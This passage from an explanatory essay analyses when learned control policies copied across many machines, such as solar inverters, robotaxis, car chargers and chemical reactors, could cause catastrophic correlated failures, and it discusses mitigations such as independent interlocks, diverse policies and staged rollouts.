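Suppose a catastrophe means many deaths from one event, or the prolonged loss of something that millions of people need. For a frozen policy to cause one, five things would probably have to be true together:

- The policy controls a large store of energy or toxic material, or a vital service.
- It has wide authority over it.
- A shift affects many units at once, or one very large unit.
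- The harm develops faster than people can respond.
- No independent protection stops it.

Nothing on this list requires intent. Each solar inverter measured its own voltage and applied its own copy of the rule. The inverters had no goal of harming the grid, exchanged no messages and never changed their own settings, so looking for hostile plans or secret communication between machines would not have revealed the danger.

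The robots and cars in the earlier sections mostly don't meet the energy condition. A 2,200-kilogram car at 100 km/h carries about 0.85 megajoules, while a tonne of petrol releases about 44,000 megajoules when it burns, roughly 50,000 times as much. A car can kill several people, but it can't threaten a town the way a chemical plant can. Disrupting vital services, however, doesn't require any single machine to be dangerous. A stationary robotaxi holds little energy but can do serious harm by blocking an ambulance.

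Wide authority is also rare today. The policy at Yokkaichi moves two valves within limits, and each robotaxi controls only itself. But small amounts of authority add up when the same policy runs in many places. Together, 500,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each would draw 3.5 gigawatts, more than the generation Spain lost in those 78 seconds. A learned policy that switched them all on or off at once could disturb a national grid, even though each copy controls only one charger. Whether this caused a blackout would depend on the grid's reserves and how close the grid already was to its limits.

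Machines with identical weights fail together only if they also meet the same conditions at the same time. Joints wear out at different times in different robots, and Waymo's school-bus fault caused separate events over weeks. Weather, a power cut, a shared data feed or a software release can affect thousands of machines within hours. Seven Waymo cars entered work zones in the Bay Area on a single day, which is a small cluster of this kind. If an ice storm hits 30,000 cars in a fleet of 100,000 and the policy fails in 1 per cent of those 30,000, there are 300 failures in one region on one day.

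The time available to respond varies widely. The inverters acted within 10 milliseconds, and the Iberian operators had little more than a minute. In Wuhan, people had hours to get passengers out. Even when a failure is slow, there may be too few people to deal with it in time, as happened with the queue in San Francisco.

Independent protection probably makes the largest difference. Suppose the same policy runs 1,000 chemical reactors, and a change in feedstock drives all of them towards a dangerous temperature in the same week. Each reactor has an interlock that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the interlocks fail independently, the average is one accident, and the chance of more than five is less than one in 1,000. If every interlock relies on the same misleading reading as the policy, all 1,000 reactors could have accidents. To be independent, the protection needs its own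 sensor and logic. It also has to suit the kind of failure that actually happens, and the Iberian emergency plans did not.

One event can cause several of the five conditions, so multiplying their individual probabilities would be wrong. In San Francisco, the same power cut knocked out traffic lights, caused gridlock and led to a surge in requests to the remote staff. Some experts suspected that it had also cut mobile phone coverage, although Waymo attributed the failure to the backlog of requests.

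### Are physical failures mostly local?

There is a strong case that the failures of robots and vehicles will stay local and limited. A robot arm can only hit what is within reach, and a skid in Phoenix doesn't spread to Tokyo the way a computer virus could. The record so far fits this view. No injuries were reported when at least 100 cars stopped on Wuhan's roads at night, and when the robot arms failed, they mostly just left tasks unfinished.

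When accidents happen one at a time, the first few also warn operators, who can then withdraw the policy everywhere. A corrected version is easier to distribute because every machine runs the same weights. A shared weakness that causes one crash a month might therefore cause only a few crashes in total. A catastrophe would require the same conditions to reach many machines, or one very dangerous plant, before anyone could act on the warning.

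Shared weights remove part of what keeps physical failures local. Two cars may be too far apart for one to skid into the other, but they can still make the same mistake in the same storm. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of copies only doubles the expected number of failures. But the total harm grows faster than the fleet when the machines depend on something limited, such as road space, remote staff or a grid's reserves. For example, a grid with 2 gigawatts of reserve might lose 1 gigawatt of generation without customers noticing, while a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts could cut off millions of people.

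The local view seems right for today's robot arms and nearly right for today's robotaxis, though robotaxis have already delayed emergency crews. It is much less convincing for grids, where fixed settings have repeatedly made many machines disconnect together, and for large hazardous plants, where a single unit can hold enough energy to do great harm. None of the learned controllers described so far clearly meets all five conditions. The danger would grow if a few suppliers sold the same policy to many plants or utilities and the owners then removed older protection that had never seemed necessary. Even then, the most plausible result would be a severe industrial accident or a long blackout, and these cases give no evidence of a threat to humanity as a whole.

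An operator can reduce the size of the worst event by running two different policies across a fleet, even if neither is more reliable than the original. Suppose 1,000 cars run the same policy, and a weakness in it stops them all once a year. If half the cars switch to a second policy with a different weakness, also triggered once a year, there are two stoppages a year of 500 cars each. The average number of stops per car is unchanged, but the largest stoppage is half the size, as long as the two weaknesses really are different. The operator must also test and maintain a second system, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid such variety because it adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely.

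Releasing an update to a few cars first is cheaper and limits the damage if the update is faulty. But the trial can reveal only faults that occur in the conditions those cars encounter, so an update that drives badly on ice could pass a July trial on 50 cars and then be released to the whole fleet.
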